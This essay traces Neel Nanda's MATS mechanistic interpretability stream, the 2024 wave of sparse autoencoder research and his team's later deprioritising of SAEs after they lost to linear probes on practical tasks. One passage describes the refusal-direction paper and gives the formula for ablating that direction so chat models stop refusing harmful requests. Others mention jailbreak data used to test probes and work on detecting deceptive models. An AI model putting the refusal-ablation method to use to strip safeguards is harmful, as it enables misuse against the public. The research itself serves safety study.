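In his description of the stream for MATS, Nanda listed what he looked for in an application. Most of the criteria would suit any empirical science: scepticism about one's own results, a willingness to run experiments rather than just read papers, and clear writing. He also listed "shared research taste", saying he wanted scholars "excited about the same kinds of research questions that I am excited about". He advised applicants not to optimise for this, and said he mentioned it only to be transparent.

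He wasn't the only mentor with such a preference. On the same MATS page, Sharkey predicted that devising their own project would neither help nor hurt applicants. He valued independence but expected most people to be worse than he was at thinking of directions that would interest him in particular. It's reasonable for mentors to prefer projects that interest them, since they will probably give better advice on questions they care about. But a large stream that selects for shared taste will still fill with people who agree with its mentor.

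Nanda also told applicants that they needed no background in the field or even in machine learning. He wrote that the field was young enough to learn quickly, "especially with me to tell you what to prioritise". This opened the stream to people a doctoral programme might have turned away. Some of his scholars therefore arrived with little basis for disagreeing with him about which agenda was promising.

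The next stage, the training phase, ran from 20 November to 22 December 2023. Nanda accepted thirty people, who watched him do research live, brainstormed open problems with him and heard him lecture on the main techniques, including SAEs. They also read four papers together. One was *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's first major SAE paper, which had come out the month before. Two of the others were also from Anthropic, so the reading list passed on the priorities of Olah's team as well as Nanda's. One discussion group considered whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all, a question Nanda might have left out if he had been trying to win converts.

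Nanda chose his scholars mainly on how they did in the sprint that ended the training phase. Ten of the thirty trainees got through, and the successful pairs continued their sprint projects in Berkeley. They had therefore chosen their topic for the next few months while Nanda was still evaluating them, knowing that most trainees would not get a place. A sensible trainee would have picked a topic Nanda was likely to find interesting. This is an inference from how the selection worked, and no scholar seems to have described choosing a topic for that reason.

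Another fourteen people audited the training for its own sake, knowing that they couldn't go on to the research phase. They brought the number Nanda taught that winter to 44, more than four times as many as he went on to supervise.

### What he tells people outside the stream

Nanda has also written a long guide for people who want to enter the field. He last revised it in September 2025, after his team had lowered the priority of SAEs, so it shows how he gives advice but not what he was recommending in early 2024. He calls it highly opinionated and apologises for linking so often to his own work, which he says he knows best.

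In the guide, Nanda tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before working up to something longer. He says that coming up with good research ideas is one of the slowest skills to learn, so beginners should "cheat" by extending a published paper or getting an idea from a mentor. He suggests several papers to start from, and links to a list of his favourite papers and a list of open problems he co-wrote. Beginners who follow this advice will avoid wasting months on a bad idea of their own, but their first projects will be close to what established researchers are already doing.

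He also recommends deliberately copying a mentor's taste. He suggests that newcomers write down their questions before each meeting and predict the mentor's answers. He also suggests that they rate a list of research ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's ratings, then discuss any large differences. This passes on one person's priorities very directly. It's also a good way to pass on judgement, which is hard to teach by other means, but how well it works depends on the mentor, and Nanda warns that many mentors have bad taste.

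Elsewhere in the guide, Nanda gives advice that works against concentration. His examples in a section on avoiding fads include research on toy models, which he became known for, and small refinements to SAEs, some of which he worked on himself. He asks readers to treat his views as nudges rather than instructions, and tells anyone who believes in a direction he has criticised to pursue it. He also suggests looking at other parts of AI safety, and says that AI control and scalable oversight seem neglected compared with his own field. But his advice to leave a topic may influence as many people as his recommendations do.

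People other than Nanda also told newcomers what to work on. A slide deck called *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from February 2024 or later, scores research areas out of ten for how much easy work is left, how excited its author is about them, and how difficult they are. Nanda isn't the author, because the slides list him among the field's early figures. Analysing circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out a task, gets 2 for excitement, with a note that "far too many people" already do it. SAEs get 6 for excitement and 10 for easy work remaining, with a warning that they don't solve the field's problems. A newcomer who took this advice could have chosen SAEs without any encouragement from Nanda.

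### Steering or self-selection?

Nanda's stream may have been large because so many newcomers already wanted to do his kind of research. MATS recorded the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds, and interpretability was the most popular area in both groups.

The applicants' interest is weak evidence that they chose freely. Nanda's videos and software may already have influenced many of them, and people who don't care about interpretability had less reason to apply to a programme known for it. The potential mentors' interests are better evidence because they were offering to teach others, so his teaching is less likely to explain those interests, although a few may have been his former scholars.

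MATS staff and Nanda had argued about a similar question in an online discussion of the winter cohort. MATS had asked scholars which organisations they wanted at a careers fair, and the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The argument began when Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, questioned whether these were the most useful places for most of the scholars to work. MATS replied that most of the scholars were working on agendas whose leading teams were at those companies.

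Akash answered that the scholars' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". MATS chose the mentors and influenced who the scholars were, so it couldn't treat the scholars' interests as fixed. Akash guessed that the programme gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. For comparison, Akash mentioned the ERA fellowship, which planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance.

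MATS said that it had tried to broaden its range but couldn't find the mentors. In summer 2023 it approached seven people in governance and strategy, and only one was interested. For the following rounds it approached 25 and heard back from seven more. It also turned away very few volunteers, about two in summer 2023. On this account, the mix of mentors mostly reflected who was willing to teach. However, MATS had said in an earlier discussion that its choice of mentors also depended partly on its funders' preferences.

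Nanda defended the scholars' career preferences, after saying that he was obviously biased as a Google DeepMind employee. Since 44% of them had worked on interpretability, he thought it made sense for them to want jobs at the companies with strong interpretability teams. This took their interest in interpretability as given, which was what Akash was disputing. Nanda added that his argument assumed people want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS, which in his experience is often but not always true. If so, a topic someone picks up in a ten-week programme can shape several years of their career.

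Another mentor tried to measure the dominance of mechanistic interpretability by counting mentors, and got about 8 out of 23 for the winter and 11 out of 39 for the following summer. Nanda helped his critics' case by replying that the number of scholars was a much better measure, since he alone had mentored ten.

Akash was right that a programme can shape its scholars' interests, and MATS had said much the same when it explained how it chose mentors. But the argument was about the balance between interpretability and other kinds of AI safety work. Nanda probably had little influence on that balance in his own stream, because people applied to it knowing what he worked on. He had much more influence over what they did within mechanistic interpretability. By then they had chosen the field, many knew little about its rival agendas, and he was teaching them and deciding who could stay.

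MATS also asked the winter scholars what they would most likely have done without the programme. Only eight of the 63, or 13%, would have done alignment research with a mentor. About a quarter would have done it without one, and a fifth would have worked at a technology company on something else. MATS was therefore mostly adding mentored researchers to AI safety rather than taking them from other mentors. The answers are weaker evidence about Nanda's stream, because the question was about losing the whole programme. If only his stream had been missing, some of his scholars might have worked under another MATS mentor on a different agenda.

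It isn't clear how often Nanda chose his scholars' topics. In summer 2023, about a quarter of all MATS scholars said they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the rest were somewhere in between. The following winter, the most common arrangement was for the mentor to "shape" the project. These figures combine all the streams, so the best remaining evidence of Nanda's influence is what his scholars worked on.

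## Did the stream cause the 2024 wave of sparse autoencoder projects?

The wave of SAE projects began outside Nanda's stream, with two papers from autumn 2023 that he didn't co-write. But his scholars took up SAEs within a few months, sooner than most of MATS, and he and his colleagues released tools that made SAE projects easier for others. It's harder to say how much of the wave would have happened without them, because newcomers had several other reasons to work on SAEs.

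### Where the method came from

The idea reached the field through *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture. Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun built artificial activations out of concepts they had chosen, then checked whether an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty could recover those concepts. It could, but the method struggled on real models. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers rebuilt the experiment. One post, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, shared new code and mentioned two more replications, including one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. The post included plans to continue "in the lead-up to SERI MATS", the programme's old name.

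Two groups then got the method working on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To measure how understandable a latent was, they had a language model describe it from passages that activated it, then use the description to predict its activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so 1 means the description predicts the activity perfectly and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

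The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, latents in the early layers scored far better than neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

They also checked whether the latents affected the model's predictions. If Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should predict that she gives it to Bob. The researchers ran the model on a version of the sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied latents from that run into the run on the original sentence until the predictions changed to match. This took fewer latents than it took components from principal component analysis, an older method.

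This paper came partly out of MATS, but not out of Nanda's stream. It gives MATS as one of Cunningham's two affiliations, and MATS's *Summer 2023* page lists the paper with Cunningham as the only scholar. The paper doesn't name a MATS mentor. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, seems the likeliest mentor, because he is the last author and the paper builds on his earlier work. Nanda is not an author and does not appear in the acknowledgements.

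The second paper was Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out a month later. Chris Olah's team had hoped to design networks whose neurons would each have one meaning, but found counterexamples that persuaded them this wouldn't be enough. They chose an SAE over more powerful ways of learning a dictionary, partly because they worried those would find concepts the model wasn't using. They studied a model with only one layer, so nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one.

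### How the laboratories scaled it up

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also took up SAEs, and named Cunningham's paper as one of its inspirations. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda began by saying they were uncertain how useful interpretability, including SAE research, would be for safety. They wanted to know whether SAEs could help with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes.

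Earlier researchers had made an anger vector by subtracting GPT-2 XL's activations on the word "Calm" from its activations on "Anger". Conmy and Nanda found a single anger latent that steered the model better than the original vector. They got mixed results when they tried this with a vector that made the model talk about weddings. Keeping only the latents they could interpret made that vector much worse.

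On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which showed that SAEs could work on a large model by extracting latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already in public use. Golden Gate Claude followed within days. In June, OpenAI released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which included SAEs for GPT-4 and used a training method that left almost no dead latents. All three laboratories with large interpretability teams were now publishing on SAEs.

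OpenAI and Google DeepMind also worked on the flaw in the earlier cat example, where the penalty made the cat latent read slightly too low. OpenAI used TopK, which fixes the number of active latents. Nanda's team published Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is, and then a simpler design called JumpReLU:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

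Here $z_i$ is the latent's score before this step and $\theta_i$ is a threshold the SAE learns during training. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their activity, so making an active latent smaller no longer reduces the penalty. In the cat example, with no bias and a threshold of 0.5, the cat latent is exactly 2 and the others are zero. A TopK SAE that keeps one latent gives the same result.

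In August, Nanda's team used JumpReLU for its largest release. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, published SAEs for every layer of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B version. They wrote that the cost of training a full set of SAEs had limited research outside industry. After Gemma Scope, students could download a full set for free.

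### What Nanda's scholars worked on

MATS's page for summer 2023 lists five papers with Nanda as an author, and none of them uses SAEs. In one, the scholars studied a single attention head in the language model GPT-2 Small. Attention heads move information between words, and this one mostly stops the model from repeating words it has already seen. The scholars' account explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Such close manual analysis was typical of the field before SAEs.

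The stream looked very different a few months later. These are the papers from the next two rounds on which Nanda appears with MATS scholars, leaving out a large joint review of the field's open problems:

| Topic | Scholars listed by MATS | Other authors | Uses SAEs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winter 2023–24** | | | |
| Attention layers | Kissane, Bloom, Krzyzanowski | Conmy, Nanda | Yes |
| Transcoders | Dunefsky, Chlenski | Nanda | Close relative |
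| **Summer 2024** | | | |
| BatchTopK, a new SAE design | Leask, Bussmann | Nanda | Yes |
| Whether SAEs find "canonical units" | Leask, Bussmann, Pearce | Bloom, Tigges, Al Moubayed, Sharkey, Nanda | Yes |
| How models recognise names | Ferrando, Obeso | Rajamanoharan, Nanda | Yes |
| Tests that erase a concept | Karvonen, Rager | Marks, Nanda | Yes |
| Learning from examples in a prompt | Kharlapenko, Shabalin | Barez, Conmy, Nanda | Yes |
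| Refusal | Syed, Arditi | Obeso, Paleka, Panickssery, Gurnee, Nanda | No |

MATS files papers by the round a scholar attended, so some came out well after 2024. The refusal paper appeared in June 2024, so its authors probably did much of the work before the summer round. Nanda's name on a paper also doesn't prove that all its scholars were in his stream. MATS's *Adam Karvonen* page confirms that Karvonen and Rager were, but Pearce wrote two other papers with Sharkey that summer and may have been Sharkey's scholar.

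In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of attention layers, where few people had tried them. They examined every attention head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% performed several unrelated tasks. They also used the SAEs to investigate why models have many seemingly redundant induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The SAEs suggested that some of these heads respond to long stretches of repeated text and others to short ones, and more rigorous tests confirmed this.

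Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski worked on a different limitation. An SAE describes a model's activations at one point but doesn't show how the model computed them. Their transcoders imitate an MLP layer, one of the blocks of neurons inside a language model. A transcoder takes the layer's input $x$ and learns to produce the layer's output:

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

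A transcoder's loss differs from an SAE's only in that the prediction $\hat{y}$ has to match the layer's output instead of its input. Researchers can then trace how latents in different layers affect each other by multiplying weights, and separate the connections that are always there from those that depend on the text. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, accuracy and readability. The method is useful and differs meaningfully from the standard SAE, so it would be unfair to say the stream merely copied Anthropic.

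BatchTopK is a smaller refinement. TopK gives every input the same number of latents, even though some inputs are more complicated than others. BatchTopK shares the total across a batch, so three inputs with six latents between them might use one, two and three. BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and performed about as well as JumpReLU.

Two of the same scholars then undermined a major hope for SAEs, that a good one would find a model's single correct list of basic concepts. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues added latents from a large SAE to a smaller one. Some of them improved it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. They also trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so large dictionaries weren't made of basic concepts. They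 recommended that researchers either look for such concepts in other ways or choose whatever size of SAE suited their task.

The refusal paper needed no SAEs at all. Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction that controlled whether it refused a harmful request. They found it much as one builds a simple linear probe, by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. If $r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they could remove it from the activations:

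$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

The model then stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. This paper used one of the simplest tools available, yet it is the stream's most cited from the SAE boom. On MATS's list for that round, it has 389 citations, while the five SAE papers with Nanda have 161 in total. Citations are a poor measure of scientific value, though, and this paper's count may partly reflect how many people want to stop a model refusing.

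MATS's lists are also incomplete. The two winter papers account for only five of Nanda's ten scholars. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, a 2024 paper on individual neurons, appears on ML Anthology's page for Nanda but not in MATS's lists. An interim report on the Alignment Forum describes a summer 2024 project in his stream on how a network trained on Othello computes the state of the board. SAEs therefore probably made up a smaller share of the stream's work than the table suggests.

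### SAE work that other people led

One of the most influential SAE papers of 2024 was *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March. They wanted to trace which latents cause a behaviour, but SAEs never rebuild activations perfectly. Their solution was to keep track of the error:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$$

In the cat example, the SAE rebuilds (1.2, 1.6) as (1.17, 1.56), so the error $\epsilon$ is (0.03, 0.04). Marks and colleagues treated this error as one more part of the circuit. As Garriga-Alonso explains, if the error matters a lot to the behaviour, the SAE has missed something important.

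They also used SAEs to repair a classifier that relied on a misleading cue. For example, a classifier trained to guess a person's profession from a biography might rely mostly on gender. A human read the latents the classifier was using and switched off those irrelevant to the task.

Nanda didn't co-write *Sparse Feature Circuits*, but two summer papers by his scholars built on it. Karvonen and Rager turned its classifier repair into an automatic test of SAE quality, and another pair adapted its circuit method to a model with 30 times as many parameters. According to MATS's *Can Rager* page, Rager had worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits* before he joined the programme. So at least one scholar was already interested in SAEs when he joined the stream.

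Sharkey has a better claim than Nanda to have started SAE work at MATS. He co-wrote the Conjecture report and the Cunningham paper. In the winter round he co-wrote a paper on "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's final predictions and so favour latents that affect the output. In the summer he co-wrote two more SAE papers, including the one on canonical units.

People outside MATS took up SAEs too. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes, recommended an outside group's work using SAEs to study an Othello network. In September 2024, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* cited new SAE papers on finding circuits and interpreting text embeddings.

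The next table uses MATS's lists to make a rough comparison between Nanda's papers and those from the rest of the programme. It counts interpretability papers, again without the joint review, and treats transcoders as SAEs. Some papers could reasonably be included or left out.

| MATS round | Papers with Nanda: on SAEs / all | Other papers: on SAEs / all |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 0 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
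| Winter 2023–24 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 10 |

Nanda's scholars moved to SAEs one round before most of the others did. His colleague Arthur Conmy was the senior author of two of the six other SAE papers from summer 2024, so people on Nanda's team supervised or co-wrote seven of that summer's eleven. This is the best evidence in the publication record that he helped spread SAEs within MATS.

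However, the same pattern would appear if everyone was reacting to Anthropic and Nanda reacted first. Between the two rounds, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that SAEs worked on large commercial models, and free tools became available. The numbers are also tiny, and moving the refusal paper to the winter round would make Nanda's figures 2 out of 3 and then 5 out of 5.

The dates rule out some explanations. Nanda's stream can't have caused the two papers that started the wave. Golden Gate Claude can't have caused the stream's first SAE projects, because posts on attention-layer SAEs were appearing by about February 2024, three months before that demonstration, according to an Alignment Forum activity log. *Towards Monosemanticity* could have inspired those projects, since Nanda's trainees read it in their first month.

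Author lists can't show who chose a topic, or what the scholars would have done without Nanda. They also miss anyone who learned about SAEs from his videos or from the training phase and then published with someone else.

### Other reasons to choose an SAE project

Anthropic had prestige and jobs to offer. Anthropic (2024) reported that its interpretability team had 17 people, had hired ten during 2023 and expected to grow substantially through 2024 and into 2025. It also said the team accounted for a significant fraction of the jobs in the field. Anyone who wanted one of those jobs had good reason to learn the team's method.

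*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists at least three former MATS scholars as authors, which gives some support to this explanation. Two of them had written interpretability papers in the programme, Cunningham on SAEs and Callum McDougall, with Nanda, on the attention head that prevents repetition. So work on SAEs wasn't the only route into Anthropic, though a newcomer in early 2024 might easily have thought it was the safest.

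Tools mattered as well. Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small in 2024, and in March he and Johnny Lin announced Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up what activates a latent. Bloom also wrote SAELens, a software library for training SAEs. With these tools, a newcomer could start examining latents on the first day. But they aren't really a rival explanation to Nanda's influence, since MATS lists Bloom as one of Nanda's scholars from the winter round, and Gemma Scope came from Nanda's team. It isn't clear how much of Bloom's work depended on the stream, but Nanda may have influenced the field more through software than through the topics of eight papers.

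SAEs also suited the length of the programme. A scholar had about ten weeks, and an SAE is a small network with a short loss function. The scholar could change one part of it, train it on a small model, and plot how accurately it rebuilt activations at each level of sparsity. An improvement on the old curve was enough for a paper. BatchTopK followed this pattern, as did two summer 2024 papers written without Nanda, one on splitting an SAE into smaller "expert" SAEs and one on letting the number of active latents vary. A project on how a model plans ahead has no such curve to improve, and might have no results after ten weeks.

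I think this is the most underrated explanation, because it would have applied under almost any mentor. It also points to a weakness in the wave, since better curves are easy to produce but don't prove that an SAE is more useful. Karvonen and Rager's paper described the lack of good performance measures as a major bottleneck.

### Stephen Casper's warning in May 2024

Newcomers could hear doubts about SAEs before the 2025 reversal. Stephen Casper, himself a MATS mentor, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, with a probability for each. That paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out two weeks later. In *EIS XIII*, written the same day, he judged that it had achieved the first three and none of the other seven.

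Casper scored the paper by adding $1-p$ points for each predicted achievement it made and subtracting $p$ points for each one it missed, where $p$ was the probability he had given that achievement. The total was −0.74. Since the paper made three of the achievements, his probabilities must have summed to 3.74, which is the number he expected it to make. The result was mildly disappointing by that measure, but the paper made every achievement he had thought more likely than not.

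His more important complaint was that Anthropic's paper didn't show that SAEs worked better than existing methods. It showed only that researchers could find striking latents and use them to change the model. In a reply to a commenter, Casper said he would have been persuaded by a test in which researchers decided in advance which changes to make to a model, made them with an SAE, and compared the results with those of other methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because training an SAE takes a lot of computing power.

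Other commenters raised similar problems. One pointed out that Anthropic hadn't tested whether turning down the flattery latents improved the model's score on a flattery benchmark. The same commenter found that some passages clearly about the dangers of AI barely activated a latent for that topic, which would make it unreliable as a warning sign. Another defended Anthropic, arguing that only it could test SAEs at that scale, while independent researchers could run some of the other experiments.

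That was a fair division of labour, and comparing SAEs with simpler methods would have suited MATS scholars. But Casper also wrote that he didn't think SAE research was misguided, and he praised *Sparse Feature Circuits* for using SAEs on a practical task. A scholar who read his post in May 2024 could still reasonably have started an SAE project, as long as it included a baseline.

Some of Nanda's scholars moved in that direction. Karvonen and Rager spent the summer on better tests for SAEs, and the paper on canonical units questioned what SAEs were finding. In his NeurIPS workshop talk that year, *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) set out to assess how well SAEs worked and what their biggest problems were. He later joined Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues in testing whether SAEs could beat existing baselines at probing, which is much closer to the comparison Casper had asked for.

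## Why did Nanda's team deprioritise sparse autoencoders?

Nanda's team deprioritised SAEs mainly because SAEs repeatedly performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. This was a big change of direction, as the team had said in an earlier progress update on the Alignment Forum that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

The first public sign of a rethink came in December 2024, when Nanda gave a talk assessing SAEs at a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. His team published its own assessment three months later.

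### A practical test for SAEs

The March 2025 post, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, with Nanda as last author, started from a problem for all SAE research. Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check whether an SAE's dictionary is correct. The team instead asked whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible.

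The team therefore needed a downstream task, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, and a baseline, meaning a simpler method for SAEs to beat. The team would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to the baseline, as long as they worked in a noticeably different way.

The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A harmful prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

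The team thought SAEs might do better here than linear probes because a linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidents of the training data. In an early version of the team's own data, the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. A probe could do well by treating a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless, but it would then fail on harmful questions. The team hoped that a probe limited to a few SAE latents, each standing for a meaningful concept, would make fewer mistakes of this kind and so generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

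They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and set aside another 1,014 for validation. A further 3,850 examples were out-of-distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training data. They came from other datasets and used jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. The team also wrote innocent prompts that looked harmful. A training prompt might ask how many words a harmful text contained, while an out-of-distribution prompt might ask for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words.

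The experiment used the 9B chat version of Gemma 2 and SAEs from Gemma Scope, the team's own release. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only $k$ latents:

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i, \qquad |S| = k$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen latents, and $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$. The team got the best results by using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. They chose $S$ in two ways, which worked about equally well. One was to take the $k$ latents whose average values differed most between harmful and harmless training examples. The other was to train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, keep the roughly $k$ latents with nonzero weights, and retrain without the penalty.

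### Linear probes did better on unfamiliar prompts

The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about twenty latents fit it and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team worried that the test was unfair to the SAEs, because it had trained them on ordinary text rather than conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

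Another experiment showed that some of the loss came from information missing from the SAE's reconstruction, which mattered much more on unfamiliar prompts. The team trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstructed activations $\hat{x}$ instead of the real activations $x$. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

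SAEs did help Smith and colleagues discover the question-mark problem, which they found by looking at which latents best separated the two kinds of prompt. They then cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. They acknowledged that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

The team didn't know why the SAEs had performed worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. The SAEs might also have represented misleading cues as cleanly as useful ones, so that a sparse probe would be no more likely to pick the useful ones. By the end, the team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should perform better.

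### Tests on probing, steering and unlearning

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but did not think it justified a change of direction on its own. They also cited several other studies.

The broadest study was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), which came out of Nanda's MATS stream and had him as its main senior author. It tested whether someone who already had five ordinary methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for this, such as deciding whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another.

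For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. They did this once without SAE probes among the options and once with them. This is stricter than trying dozens of SAEs and reporting only the best test score, which will produce some wins by luck.

With plenty of data, this procedure selected SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly, which wasn't surprising because SAEs lose some information. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that ought to favour a short list of meaningful concepts. They used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half the labels, or changed the kind of text in the test. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

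In one of the failures, a latent for the phrase "living room" identified sentences containing it with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win. Several early successes disappeared when they improved the baselines. Letting SAE probes use the whole prompt instead of just the last token raised their win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use the whole prompt too. They also thought at first that only SAEs could expose certain dataset flaws, such as AI-written texts tending to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. Nanda suggested checking which words an ordinary probe responded to most, and that also revealed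 this flaw, although it was easier to find with an SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones. Four of the eight came from Nanda's team or his scholars. This is the most awkward result for the stream's earlier work, because those designs had produced better curves but had not made SAEs measurably better at this task.

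Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took the names of 500 concepts at each of four points in the models from published labels for Gemma Scope latents. In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

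$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. Golden Gate Claude would often have failed this test, because it talked about the bridge whatever anyone asked. These are the average results for some of the methods:

| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
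| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detection, where they outperformed SAEs, but they were worse than SAEs for steering. Subtracting average activations, which is how Nanda's scholars had found the refusal direction, outperformed SAEs at both.

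The last two rows suggest that many of the latents had poor labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, SAEs became nearly as good at detection as the best methods, but their steering didn't improve. Wu and colleagues accepted that poor automatic labels explained at least part of the SAEs' weak performance.

The remaining study was about unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. In 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried to make a model forget facts about biological weapons by fixing the values of related latents. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than the baselines.

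Smith and colleagues called these other studies "parallel external work", but much of it came from people close to Nanda. He was the senior author of the probing study, Conmy was on his team, and Wu and colleagues thanked him for suggestions on choosing latents. Both the probing and steering studies relied heavily on Gemma Scope, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model with SAEs that another group had trained.

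Results from other teams were mixed. Smith and colleagues reported that Apollo Research had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception, while Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs at detecting the misuse of biology. Together, the studies are good evidence that the SAEs available in early 2025 rarely beat alternatives that need little compute, but weaker evidence about how well future SAEs could perform.

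### What the team announced

The team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs "for the moment". It planned to explore model diffing (working out what differs between two models) and to study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It also wanted to interpret models that reason at length before answering.

Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They wrote that heavy investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform everything else in interpretability, which now looked less likely. They didn't estimate how much investment would have been right.

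The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might come back to them if someone made progress on the main problems. They rejected the idea that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them, and included a new way of training SAEs in the same post.

Nanda's team wanted future research to focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks. This was an implicit criticism of their own work, since Gated SAEs and JumpReLU were both attempts to improve that trade-off. They also thought related methods, including the transcoders that two of Nanda's scholars had worked on, were unlikely to lead to a major advance soon and might never do so.

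### Was probing a fair test of SAEs?

Marks, who led *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that the experiment didn't really test SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people could understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might still generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and if they don't, a better SAE wouldn't have helped.

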